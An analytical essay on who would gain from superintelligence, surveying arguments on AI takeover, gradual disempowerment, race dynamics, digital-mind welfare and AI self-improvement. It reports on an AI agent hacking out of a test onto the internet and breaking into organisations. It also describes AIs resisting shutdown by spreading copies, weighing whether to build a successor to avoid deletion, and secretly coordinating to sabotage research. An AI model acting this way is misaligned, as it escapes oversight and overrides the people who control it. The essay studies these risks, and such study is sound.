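# Who would gain from superintelligence: the AI itself, its builders, or everyone

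## Who could gain, and what gaining means

Superintelligence is an AI system that greatly outperforms humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one, but companies are trying, and some governments have begun to treat the attempt as a contest between nations. If someone succeeds, the gains could go to the company or state that built the system, the company's shareholders, most people alive, or the system itself. Possibly no human would gain. A country has a reason to race if it expects to gain greatly from winning, but if it expects superintelligence to destroy whoever builds it, it has a reason to stop and to want its rivals to stop too.

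### The basic terms

Superintelligence has no agreed definition. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and use a definition close to the one above because it is the least controversial. Writers often shorten artificial superintelligence to "ASI" and distinguish it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. The gap between them could be large. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are ahead of frogs or fieldmice.

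Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, whether or not it is superintelligent. Holden Karnofsky wrote this definition in 2016 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal adopt it in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a draft research agenda. They point out that it is based on outcomes, while terms like AGI are based on the technology. A system that did most office work could transform the economy without being smarter than people. A superintelligence would change little if it never left the laboratory, and even wide use would not make its effects immediate. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* summarises work by the economist Ben Jones, who finds that the need for physical experiments, regulators' approval and people willing to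 adopt new things would slow innovation even with unlimited machine intelligence.

Loss of control is a state in which no human group can correct, restrain or shut down an AI system that acts against human wishes. An AI that misbehaves until an engineer switches it off doesn't qualify. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count a case as loss of control only if regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They report that some experts take outcomes as bad as human extinction seriously, while others find them implausible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two ways control could be lost. AI systems may actively undermine the controls on them, or people may passively give control away, for instance by relying on AI for more and more decisions.

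*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) fairly criticizes much of this literature for never explaining what control is. The omission matters for the question of who gains. A country might hand its budget, courts and power grid to AI systems that run them well. Its citizens may be richer than ever, but they may also have no way to change course, and they would discover this only when the systems began to run things badly. By the definition above, that is when they lose control. Until then, they have higher incomes but lack the option to change course, and it is not obvious how to weigh one against the other.

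### The candidates

The AI itself could end up with the power and resources, but it would gain from them only if a machine can be better or worse off at all, which philosophers dispute.

The company that builds the system would gain profit, especially rent, which is income above what it takes to keep a firm, worker or asset in its present use, usually due to scarcity or market power. Its state would gain tax revenue and perhaps military strength. People tend to treat the company and the state as one ("America wins", "China wins"), which I think hides a conflict between them. A government can tax, regulate or seize a company, but a company with a superintelligence might be able to resist.

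Owners of capital hold shares, land, chips and power stations. The part of national income that goes to them, the capital share, would rise if machines took over work that people now do for wages. Workers and consumers are mostly the same people, and AI may lower both the wages they earn and the prices they pay. As consumers, they keep the consumer surplus, the difference between what they would have paid for something and what they did pay. A bookkeeper could lose her salary but get better medical advice for a few dollars a month than anyone can buy today at any price.

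AI use already varies widely between countries. Bengio and colleagues estimate that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10 percent does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Countries that import AI may not gain from it either. In a model by the economists Athey and Morton, which Agrawal and colleagues describe, workers in these countries can lose their jobs and then purchasing power as well, because monopoly suppliers take the surplus.

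The last group on the list is future people, and whether they belong there depends on one's ethics. On the person-affecting view, an outcome should be judged by its effects on people who exist, not on people who might come to exist. Someone who rejects this view may care more about the next thousand years than about anyone's financial gains.

Economists have measures for some of this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose tracking the shares of income going to labour and capital, inequality within and between countries, and the terms of trade (the prices of a country's exports relative to those of its imports). They add that welfare also depends on health, happiness and meaning. The later version of their agenda, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), treats income distribution and decision-making power as separate challenges. This seems right, because a household's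 income can rise while its influence over decisions shrinks.

### Better off than before, or better off than a rival

An absolute gain leaves someone better off than before, while a relative gain leaves them better off than a rival. The Open University's *Relative gains* uses the example of China and the United States to explain that some analysts think states will give up quite large absolute gains to protect their relative position. According to Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), neoliberal institutionalists assume states care mainly about absolute gains and so stress the prospects for cooperation, while structural realists assume states care largely about relative gains and so stress conflict.

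Suppose two rival countries each have a national income of 100. One builds a superintelligence, keeps control of it, and sees its income rise to 400. The other buys the new medicines and software, copies some of the science, and reaches 150. The second country has gained in absolute terms, by about as much as it would from twenty years of growth at 2 percent. But it has lost relative to its rival, because their incomes were equal and its own is now only a little over a third of its rival's.

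Roussel and colleagues call this kind of result a safe loss, meaning that the rival wins, nothing catastrophic happens, and the loser may still enjoy some spill-over. How bad it is depends on what they call the winner's advantage, which runs from 0, where the first to succeed is no better off than the runner-up, to 1, where the winner takes all. The poorer country keeps its 150 if the richer one goes on trading, but the richer one can take the 150 away if it turns its lead into a decisive advantage, one large enough to overpower every rival, including nuclear-armed ones. So a government that feels no envy can still fear a relative loss because it expects an absolute loss to follow.

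Relative gain between two rivals is zero-sum, so no treaty can give both more of it, but a treaty can give both an absolute gain or spare both an absolute loss. Loss of control would be one such shared loss. Roussel and colleagues treat it as a public cost, which falls on both the builder and the rival.

The same distinction applies inside a country. In a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, also in the volume that Agrawal and colleagues introduce, labour's share of income approaches zero even though people still do some work. Wages need not be small as a result. If labour's share fell from 60 percent to 6 percent while national income grew twentyfold, workers as a group would earn twice as much as before. But income may not grow that much, and the growth may not reach wages. In Restrepo's model, wages may settle at the cost of the computing power needed to replicate a person's work.

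### Four outcomes

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that dangers would remain even if humans aligned superintelligence, meaning gave it the aims they intended. Many people who expect superintelligence think instead that the result is all or nothing: either humans fail to align it and lose power for good, or they succeed and use it to solve every other problem. One of the remaining dangers the paper lists is a takeover by whichever humans control the system. If such a takeover is possible, "humans keep control" covers several outcomes, in which quite different groups gain.

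| | Humans lose control | One group controls the system | A few owners profit | Gains spread widely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | Holds the power; may or may not benefit | Serves the group | Serves paying customers | Benefits only if it has interests |
| The company that builds it | Loses | Wins if it is the group, or useful to it | Gains most | Gains, but keeps less |
| That company's state | Loses | Wins if it is the group; may fall if not | Gains if it can tax the profits | Gains, with a smaller lead |
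| Owners of capital | Lose | Keep what the group lets them keep | Gain | Gain less |
| Workers and consumers | Lose, though perhaps slowly in the passive form | Depend on the group's goodwill | Cheaper goods, weaker wages | Gain |
| Other countries | Lose | Lose ground, perhaps independence | Importers may lose outright | Gain |
| Future people | May never exist | Inherit the group's choices | Inherit the inequality | Gain, if the sharing lasts |

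The outcomes can also follow one another. Owners who profit enough may become the group that controls the system, and a group that controls it may later lose control.

### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that some remedies, including agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. How much time is left depends on how much of that research AI can already do. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. At that pace, the figure for October would be at least half an hour. PostTrainBench, which appeared the same year, tests whether AI agents can automate post-training,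 the refinement of a language model after its initial training. Rendall and colleagues cite it in October 2026 when they argue that the early stages of the feedback loop between AI and AI research are arguably visible, given how much AI engineering now relies on coding agents. They are right to say "arguably", since writing code faster is only part of doing research. Still, the people who would have to negotiate over the gains can no longer count on having decades to do so.

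### Four views and where they part

Some people expect only the AI to gain, because nobody would keep control of it. Rendall and colleagues treat this as a serious risk rather than a certainty. They warn that an escaped superintelligence "might itself become the hierarch", meaning a single ruler over the world's states, which have never had one.

Others expect that whichever country builds superintelligence first will win. Donald Trump's version is "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a more careful version in June 2024. He wanted the United States to compete hard, partly so that it could use some of its lead to work on safety.

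A third view is that most people alive today would gain. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't take this for granted, but they say it could mean much longer healthy lives and enough material abundance to give everyone a lifestyle that today's billionaires would envy. The opposing view is that a few owners or rulers would take most of the gains, through market power, a fall in labour's share of income, or a seizure of political power.

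Much of the disagreement over who would gain depends on whether people can keep control of a superintelligence. If control fails badly enough, no one will be alive to collect the profits or honour a treaty. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement among experts to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them.

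If control holds, analysts still disagree about how much a country would gain by being first. Some fear that a superintelligence could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could thwart these efforts, and others expect spying to erase any lead. If either objection is right, a country would lose less by going slowly.

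A country can win the race to superintelligence while most of its citizens receive little of the income. Competition between AI suppliers would push prices down and pass the gains to users. A monopoly would keep the gains unless a government taxed its profits and paid out the revenue.

A promise to share the gains from superintelligence is worth little unless someone can enforce it. Before the race to build it ends, every competitor has some reason to promise its rivals a share, since each might lose. Afterwards, the winner may no longer need anything from the others and could break its promise without penalty. If the others could enforce the promise, coming second would be tolerable, and competitors would have much less reason to race.

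## The view that the AI itself would be the only winner

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold the most uncompromising version of the view that only the AI would gain. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that spent years on the theory of making a superintelligence safe and now campaigns against building one. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods would kill every human, including its builders.

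The AI would "win" by ending up with the power and the resources, whether or not it could benefit from them.

### The argument

It has four steps:

1. The prize for building a superintelligence (profit, cures, military power) goes only to someone who controls the system.
2. Today's methods would not give anyone control of a superintelligence.
3. A superintelligence that nobody controls would pursue goals of its own, and would use up land, energy and materials that people need to live.
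4. Whoever builds it therefore loses along with everyone else, and gets nothing for having come first.

Most people would agree that humans need to control a superintelligence to benefit from it, just as a general has no use for missiles that choose their own targets. But a superintelligence might do a great deal of good with nobody in charge of it. Rendall and colleagues cite writers who think it might adopt the values that people would hold if they were impartial and ideally rational. Yudkowsky believed something similar around 2000, when he wanted to build a superintelligence as fast as possible, but he later changed his mind. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that a superintelligence would adopt such values. Philosophers disagree about whether all sufficiently intelligent beings would arrive at the same moral insights, and a system might recognise those insights without acting on them.

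This view depends mostly on the claim that control would fail. Yudkowsky and Soares base that claim on how AIs are trained. Engineers run a program that adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well. They don't write the AI's goals themselves, and nobody can yet work out the goals from the numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who liked sweet, energy-rich food because the energy kept them alive, but their descendants also enjoy sweeteners that contain almost no energy. Nobody would have predicted this just from watching early humans eat fruit. Training an AI to be helpful could likewise give it a goal that makes it act helpfully during training but not once it has more options.

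Good behaviour in tests would not prove that an AI has the goals its trainers intended. Reinforcement learning rewards an AI for doing what its trainers want, but it tells them little about why the AI does it. Rendall and colleagues point out that many different goals would produce the same behaviour. Today's most advanced systems can also often tell when someone is testing them.

Engineers in other fields learn from their failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers could do this only while their systems are too weak to overpower them. They think a developer would at some point have to rely on methods that had worked on weaker systems, and nobody would then be able to correct an error. Many AI researchers expect to learn enough from a long series of gradually stronger systems that the step to one capable of overpowering them would be small.

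A superintelligence would be hard to switch off, because almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep itself running. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it could spread copies of itself over the internet or persuade people to leave it on. They also quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who imagines it sending its source code to foreign governments and promising them world domination. A race would make that offer more tempting, since a government that is losing has the most to gain from accepting.

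None of this requires the AI to hate anyone or to be conscious. Yudkowsky's best-known line, quoted in Skeptic magazine, is that humans are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023), Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compares humans to the West African black rhino. He writes that people had nothing against the rhinos, but humans were cleverer and had other plans for the habitat and the horns. He thinks a superintelligence with almost any open-ended goal would try to preserve itself and gather resources.

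Whether a goal is open-ended matters because a system whose only goal was to prove one theorem would have no use for the Earth's resources once it had finished. A system that wanted to prove as many theorems as possible could always use more electricity. Limited goals would therefore be much safer, if engineers knew how to build systems with them, but a system with a thousand limited goals and one open-ended goal would still have a use for all the resources it could get.

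In Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, Tegmark describes an incident of July 2026 that he sees as an early warning. During what was supposed to be a controlled test, an OpenAI agent worked on a task for four and a half days, hacked its way onto the open internet, and broke into four organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is good evidence that present systems will break rules to complete a task, but much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would take the Earth's resources for itself. People had set the agent's task, its developer could still switch it off, and Tegmark acknowledges that it did no enormous harm.

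### Why coming first would not help

Tegmark called the contest a "suicide race" at a technology conference in Lisbon in November 2024, when a moderator asked how America should respond to China's progress in AI. He answered that whoever gets AGI first will lose control of it and ruin things for everyone, according to Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI*. He also compared losing control to walking off a cliff (Davies, 2024, *Elon Musk could calm the AI arms race*). He was speaking of AGI, and it isn't obvious why a system about as capable as a person would be fatal. On Democracy Now! he explained that AGI would set off an intelligence explosion.

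Tegmark drew a hopeful conclusion from this view. The Chinese government likes its power, he said, so it has no reason to let a Chinese company build something that would take that power away, and the same goes for Washington. He predicted that each government would impose safety standards at home out of self-interest, and that the two would then press other countries to sign a moratorium. The reasoning is sound only for leaders who expect to lose control. Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI policy until August 2025, said in Time's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* that most people in the administration thought talk of an intelligence explosion was overblown. In July 2026 Trump was still saying that he didn't want to restrict the companies, because America might come second to China.

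Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers for the research group AI Impacts, made a more careful version of the argument in *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, a 2023 article for Time. In a classic arms race, both sides spend heavily and neither gets ahead, but each could in principle win. With advanced AI, she wrote, the winner may be the AI, in which case rushing can be a losing move even for a selfish player. She compares this to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person sprints because he thinks another person might, and he trusts himself to sprint more carefully. A company that thinks of itself as the responsible one could talk itself into racing by the same reasoning.

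Grace says "may" because she thinks the right move depends on several quantities that simple models leave out, including how much a slower pace improves safety, how far one side's safety work protects the others, and whether coming second would be a small loss or a disaster. For some values of these, racing would still be the better choice.

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, responds to people who say AI must be a race because everyone is visibly racing. She replies that what people are doing can differ from what would serve their interests, since they can play chess as hard as they like in a room where all the prizes are for checkers. She pictures rival cities, each dragging a large wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies can do the same. The horses may hold treasure or enemy soldiers, and she leaves open which. She asks only whether seeing other cities drag horses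 in is a good enough reason to fetch the biggest one. It clearly isn't, although a city that expected treasure would be right to hurry.

Rendall and colleagues make the same point about states when they warn that an escaped superintelligence could become the hierarch. The journalist Billy Perrigo wrote in the September 2025 Time article that some scientists think "rogue AI itself" might win the race, rather than America or China.

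Perrigo's article describes a war game in Paris in which former officials and researchers played the rival powers. Neither side spent much on safety, and one of them released a system it wasn't sure of, which escaped and killed everyone. This outcome is weak evidence about how dangerous AI is, because the organisers admit they wrote the danger into the rules. The players' choices are more interesting, because they kept racing even though the moderator had told them that a catastrophe was only a matter of time unless someone invested in safety.

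### The slower route

An AI might also gain power without seizing it. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, expects people either to hand power to AI or to have it taken from them. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) calls AI the race's "inevitable winner" because it would be a faster, smarter and cheaper alternative to people, first in the economy and eventually in running civilisation.

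*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how the handover could happen. It starts from the premise that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers, and customers with wages to spend. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and can't ignore them for long if they can strike, desert or refuse to pay. Elections and laws give people formal control, but they work better when those people are hard to replace. If AI could do nearly all the work more cheaply, this dependence would disappear, and people would have only elections and laws to rely on.

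Oil states are a partial precedent. A government funded by oil revenue needs little from its citizens and often gives them little say. A government that collected most of its taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position, except that it could also use AI to staff its police and army.

Kulveit and colleagues think the losses would reinforce each other. Companies that profit from automation could spend some of that money lobbying for more automation. AI systems would write much of the news and entertainment that shapes voters' opinions, and people who objected would have lost the power to strike. Each step could look sensible at the time. A firm that kept human managers on principle would lose business to a firm that didn't, and a ministry that insisted on reading every decision would fall behind one that let software decide. People might end up unable to change course, which is the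 passive form of loss of control, and could eventually lose the means to stay alive.

The obvious objection is that if every AI system does what its owner asks, the owners should keep their power, leaving a few rich humans in charge rather than none. One answer is that competition would push owners to delegate decisions to AI too, until they were approving decisions they no longer understood. Another is that ownership is only a legal claim that courts and police must enforce, and by then AI systems would be running those as well. The objection still has force, because a few humans would probably have nearly all the influence for a while before humans lost it altogether, and nobody knows how long that period would last. Owners who foresaw the danger could also use their AI systems to look for a way to avoid it.

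The slower route gives companies a much better reason to race. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, the winner has no time to benefit, but in Kulveit and colleagues' story, the first company to automate an industry could make a fortune for years, and its shareholders might stay rich for the rest of their lives before anything went wrong. Aguirre says companies are tempted by the chance to replace human labour and so capture a significant fraction of the world's annual output, which is about $100 trillion. On the slower route, there would also be no moment when the danger became obvious and everyone could agree to stop.

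Some of the people building these systems share the worry. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports on a post in which Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that nobody should be comfortable with a "handover" of society to AI. He thinks the industry can avoid one, but only if all of it changes course.

### How likely does failure have to be?

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is true only if failure is nearly certain, which is a demanding standard. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI systems pose a large risk to human existence or that they pose none.

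The case against racing can hold even if the builder would probably keep control of its superintelligence. Suppose a government rates its present position at 100, being first with a superintelligence it controls at 150, coming second to a rival that controls one at 80, and loss of control at 0. Suppose it is also sure to finish first if it tries. If nobody else would build one, trying is worth 150 multiplied by the chance of keeping control, which is less than 100 whenever the chance of losing control exceeds one in three. A 40 percent risk would therefore make building a mistake.

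The answer changes if the rival will build a superintelligence anyway and is just as likely to lose control of it. The government is then choosing between 150 and 80, each multiplied by the same chance of survival, so it should race at any risk short of certainty. At certainty both options are worth nothing, so even on Yudkowsky and Soares's view, it has no selfish reason to stop alone. But it has a strong reason to want an agreement under which neither side builds, because that would keep it at 100.

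Stopping alone can make sense if competition makes failure more likely. Rendall and colleagues think it would, since a race leaves less time for safety research and makes it harder for the rivals to cooperate on it. If an unhurried rival would run a 20 percent risk of failure, letting it go first is worth 64. Racing is worth less than that if it raises the risk above about 57 percent.

These results depend a lot on how bad defeat is. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. An official who rates life under the rival at 0, the same as losing control, would accept any risk short of certainty to keep the rival from winning. Others see the bad outcome itself as less of a loss. Nick Bostrom,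 long a philosopher at Oxford, points out that everyone alive today will die anyway without some great advance in medicine.

If the risk is small, the case against building is weaker. James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, and that ignoring the danger would be foolish even for someone who thinks it probably unfounded. The danger does deserve attention, but in the example above, a 5 percent risk leaves building worth about 142, well above 100. A government with those values should spend a lot on safety and then build. To show that it shouldn't build at all, one has to show that the risk is high, or that extinction is far worse than assumed here. Someone who counts future people would argue that extinction is that much worse.

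### Would it leave humans a share?

Even if humans lost control of a superintelligence, they might survive because sparing them would take few of its resources. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence that could build solar collectors throughout the solar system would give up almost nothing by leaving the planet alone.

Even if sparing humans took few of the AI's resources, it would still need a reason to do so. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI, suggested one in exchanges with Yudkowsky and Soares in 2022 and 2023. Companies train AI on human writing and judgements, so it may pick up a slight concern for people even if its main goals are alien. Humans show some concern for weaker creatures, and many would pay a little to keep a species alive. If the AI cared about humans even a trillionth as much as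 about everything else, that might be enough for it to spare them.

Yudkowsky replied in a 2024 essay, *The Sun Is Big, But Superintelligences Will Not Spare Earth a Little Sunlight*. He compares the sunlight that reaches Earth to the same fraction of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate. He puts that fortune at $170 billion, which makes the fraction about $77. Arnault wouldn't notice losing $77, but he wouldn't give it to a stranger who asked. Yudkowsky argues that the rich don't give money away just because the amount is small, and that a system with an open-ended goal has a use for every last billionth of its resources.

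This is a good reply to anyone who argues only that the AI would give up very little by sparing humans. It doesn't answer Christiano, because Arnault does give money to things he cares about. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that a slight concern picked up by accident would probably be for something slightly different, much as people who liked wolves ended up breeding pugs. An AI that cared a little about humans might keep some other creature it found more satisfying, or keep humans in conditions that no human would choose. They may be right, but they also say that nobody understands the training process, so it is hard to see how anyone could be confident about its side effects.

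Other people hope that humans and a superintelligence would both gain by trading. Economists since David Ricardo have shown that two parties can both gain from trade even when one of them is better at making everything. Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but objects that it doesn't guarantee the weaker party earns enough to live on, and that it assumes the stronger party can't take what the weaker one has. Horses could still pull carts after the tractor arrived, but their work no longer paid for their feed, and many were slaughtered. If the field that feeds a worker could instead power machines that do her job a thousand times over, an AI strong enough to take the field would gain more by taking it than by trading with her.

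The timing also counts against the hopeful view. An AI that would willingly leave humans a planet later on might kill many of them first. The Earth is a trivial part of the solar system, but a new superintelligence would start there, and people use nearly everything that would be within its reach. It would also have a reason to disarm them, since they could try to switch it off or build a competitor. Tegmark imagines robots that want to cover California with data centres and meet residents who won't let them demolish their homes. In the interview that InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом* (2026) summarises, he says that people keep horses, which they find useful or simply like, and destroy ants that get in their way.

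Humans would be far better off if the AI spared them than if it killed them, but the builder would gain little over its rivals. An AI that kept humans alive out of slight concern, or because doing so took so few resources, would have no particular reason to give its makers more than anyone else. The country that built it first would receive the same share as the country that came second, and neither could demand more.

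## Whether an AI can gain at all

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that only the AI would win doesn't depend on whether winning would benefit the AI. An AI could gain in at least three senses: it could achieve its goals, acquire resources and power, or have a life that goes well for it. These tend to go together in people, which makes them easy to confuse, but a machine can have one without the others.

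A system can achieve goals without being conscious. A chess program works towards checkmate and finds another route when its opponent blocks the first, but nobody supposes that it enjoys winning. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, writes about the fears and beliefs of AI systems, but adds that readers can take these words as metaphors, since a capable enough system will act as if it had such states. Having resources and power doesn't require consciousness either, since a company can own a copper mine and win a lawsuit without feeling anything.

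A system could have enormous power and still never achieve its goal, for instance if it took over every computer on Earth to prove a theorem that is false. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) gives the opposite example of a mind that wants at least fourteen stars to exist, which would already have what it wanted even if it owned nothing.

Whether a machine's life can go well for it depends on what makes any life go well. The machine has to be conscious if the answer is pleasure, but perhaps not if the answer is getting what one wants. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a convenient explanation of a system's behavior can include preferences, whether or not the system feels anything. On the simplest version of this theory, the mind that wants fourteen stars is doing very well, which many people would take as a reason to doubt the theory. Some philosophers therefore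 count only reasonable preferences, which excludes an obsession with counting the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns. Other theories list goods such as knowledge, achievement and friendship, and a machine without feelings might have some of these.

If welfare requires consciousness and a superintelligence has none, it could take over the world and harm humans without benefiting anyone, even itself.

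### How much a digital mind could gain

Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably built AI could be conscious, and argue that it could get far more welfare than a human from the same resources. They call such a being a super-beneficiary. The idea goes back to Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a 1974 objection to utilitarianism. The monster gains more from every sacrifice than others lose, so utilitarians seem bound to sacrifice everyone to it.

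The paper lists nine ways a digital mind could become a super-beneficiary. One is by needing fewer resources to live. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, the same energy would support 120 times as much life.

Digital minds could also run faster than brains. Shulman and Bostrom think that one with humanlike abilities could run thousands of times faster, perhaps millions, and so live thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Running faster takes more hardware, roughly in proportion at first, so each subjective year wouldn't be much cheaper, but one individual could use far more of them. A rich digital mind could buy a thousand extra subjective years within a calendar year, which a human billionaire can't do at any price.

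Engineers might also design minds that enjoy life more. Human pleasures fade through boredom and tolerance because evolution favoured reproduction over happiness. Evolution may also have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having more offspring, while no single meal matters nearly as much. Shulman and Bostrom suggest, more speculatively, that a designed mind could have pleasures as intense as the pain of the worst torture.

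Some of the other routes depend on one's theory of welfare. A mind might have preferences that are very easy to satisfy, or unusually strong ones. Strength is hard to compare between minds. Multiplying all the numbers that describe a mind's preferences by ten wouldn't change any of its choices, so we can't tell from choices alone whether one mind wants something ten times as much as another. A mind much smaller or larger than a human one might also produce more welfare from the same resources, since it would be a coincidence if human size were best. If welfare grows more slowly than resource use as minds get bigger, many tiny minds would produce the most welfare, and if it grows faster, a few giant ones would.

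Finally, digital minds could multiply as fast as anyone could build the hardware. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that this argument conflates the claim that one digital mind could outweigh a human with the claim that a large number of them could do so collectively. The objection is right, and it matters for who gains. A billion digital minds might have a great deal of welfare in total without any of them doing especially well. Shulman and Bostrom themselves expect economic pressure to lead to outdated minds being erased and replaced by newer ones on the same hardware, which could mean vast numbers of very short lives. AI systems as a group could then hold most of the world's wealth while most individual systems benefited little from it.

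Sharing a country with such minds would be difficult even if they were friendly. Suppose a government pays everyone a basic income, including digital minds. As they multiplied, an equal payment would fall below what a human needs to live. If the government instead spent the money where it did the most good, it might buy a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a human. Digital minds could also outvote humans, and so decide who pays tax and who owns what.

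Shulman and Bostrom favour a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 percent of resources and humans get 0.01 percent. Someone who wanted to maximise total welfare would get about 99.99 percent of what they hoped for. Humans might do more than 90 percent as well as if they kept everything, because digital minds would make the world much richer. If output grew a millionfold, 0.01 percent of it would be a hundred times what the world produces today. It would be harder to make the arrangement last once digital minds outnumber humans. One approach would be to create mostly minds that want it to last, although Shulman and Bostrom see an ethical problem in engineering consent.

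### Which AI would gain

The "AI" in "the AI wins" may also be more than one party, because the first system to escape human control might not keep its power for long if it could build a more capable one. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that it would have good reason not to build one, because its successor would threaten it in the same way that it threatens humans.

He asks what would happen if a system that makes paper clips built a better system. If it gave the successor a different goal, such as collecting steel, the successor might dismantle the original for its steel. If it gave the successor its own objective, and that objective rewarded each system for the clips it made itself, the successor would be a stronger competitor.

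It could instead tie both systems to a single shared score. Salib thinks this would fail too, because training tends to produce goals that only resemble what the trainer rewards. The old system might have come to care about bending metal, since that is how it earned its rewards. The new one might find that casting clips is quicker and come to care about that instead. It would then make more clips, but in a way the old system would consider a waste of metal.

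Salib argues that an AI would face the same risk in improving itself as in building a rival, because the improved system might have different goals and would want to keep them. To install its present goals in the new system, the old one would first have to work out what they were, which humans can't yet do either.

Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Salib. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website for their book, they say that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any aim. However, being smarter helps with an aim only if the AI still has that aim after the improvement. Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that an AI might learn to understand and edit its own weights, or build a more comprehensible AI. A system that could do this well enough would avoid Salib's problem. Salib accepts that a system that had solved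 alignment could improve itself safely. It might even be glad to be replaced by a successor that shared its highest priorities.

Much therefore depends on the order in which AI systems become able to see the danger, improve AI, and align what they build. Salib considers all six possible orders and thinks the one just given is the most likely, because most people can understand the danger, only a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He predicts that progress would stall at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way", which would give humans a chance to solve alignment first. If alignment turned out to be easier than improving AI, humans would probably solve it soon, since they can already improve AI.

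The argument's weak point is whether AIs would get what they want. Developers decide what to build, and coding agents already do much of the engineering. Salib recognises that humans could lose the benefit of any pause by building a superintelligence themselves.

An AI with a choice might also decide that building a successor was worth the risk. Suppose it would achieve 10 units of its goal if it stayed as it was, 100 if it built a successor that shared the goal, and none if it built one that didn't. It should build the successor if the chance that the successor would share its goal is above one in ten. If its developer planned to delete it next month, it would have even less reason not to build one.

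Salib suggests that AIs might instead work together to sabotage human research, and that they could coordinate more easily than people, perhaps by showing one another their code. This might stop humans from building something worse, but humans would hardly be safe if their AI systems secretly decided which research could succeed.

### Could an AI's gain make up for human loss?

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that humans should let artificial beings replace them once those beings could have much better lives and use resources more efficiently. Shiller assumes that engineers will be able to give artificial minds any morally relevant trait, including consciousness, and to leave out human failings such as cruelty and ageing.

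Shiller's main principle is that people should greatly improve the lives of future generations if they can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who those future people are. Most people already think it would be wrong to damage the climate for a small gain, even if the people who later suffered would not have existed otherwise. Shiller sees no good way to accept a duty not to make the future worse while rejecting a similar reason to make it better. The land and energy that support humans could support better artificial lives, so he concludes that humans should engineer their own extinction.

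Shiller imagines a gentle human extinction in which each generation might be much smaller than the last, with artificial descendants for company. Nobody would be forced to take part or barred from having children. He leaves open whether replacement is a duty or merely the decent thing to do.

Some people would rather use technology to improve humans. Shiller answers that designing new minds is probably easier than repairing evolved ones, and that human bodies would still need a lot of food and space. Others think struggle gives life depth. He replies that designers could give a mind as much struggle as is good for it, and that humans are unlikely to have the ideal amount by luck. He tells people who value humans for the sake of diversity that a token number could remain in small communities.

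This last reply weakens the case for extinction. If a small human population can stay, Shulman and Bostrom's compromise looks much better than replacement, because it gives artificial minds nearly everything and lets humans survive. Shiller was thinking mainly about the Earth's resources, where more for one group can mean less for the other. If artificial minds could use resources elsewhere, they would gain very little from human extinction.

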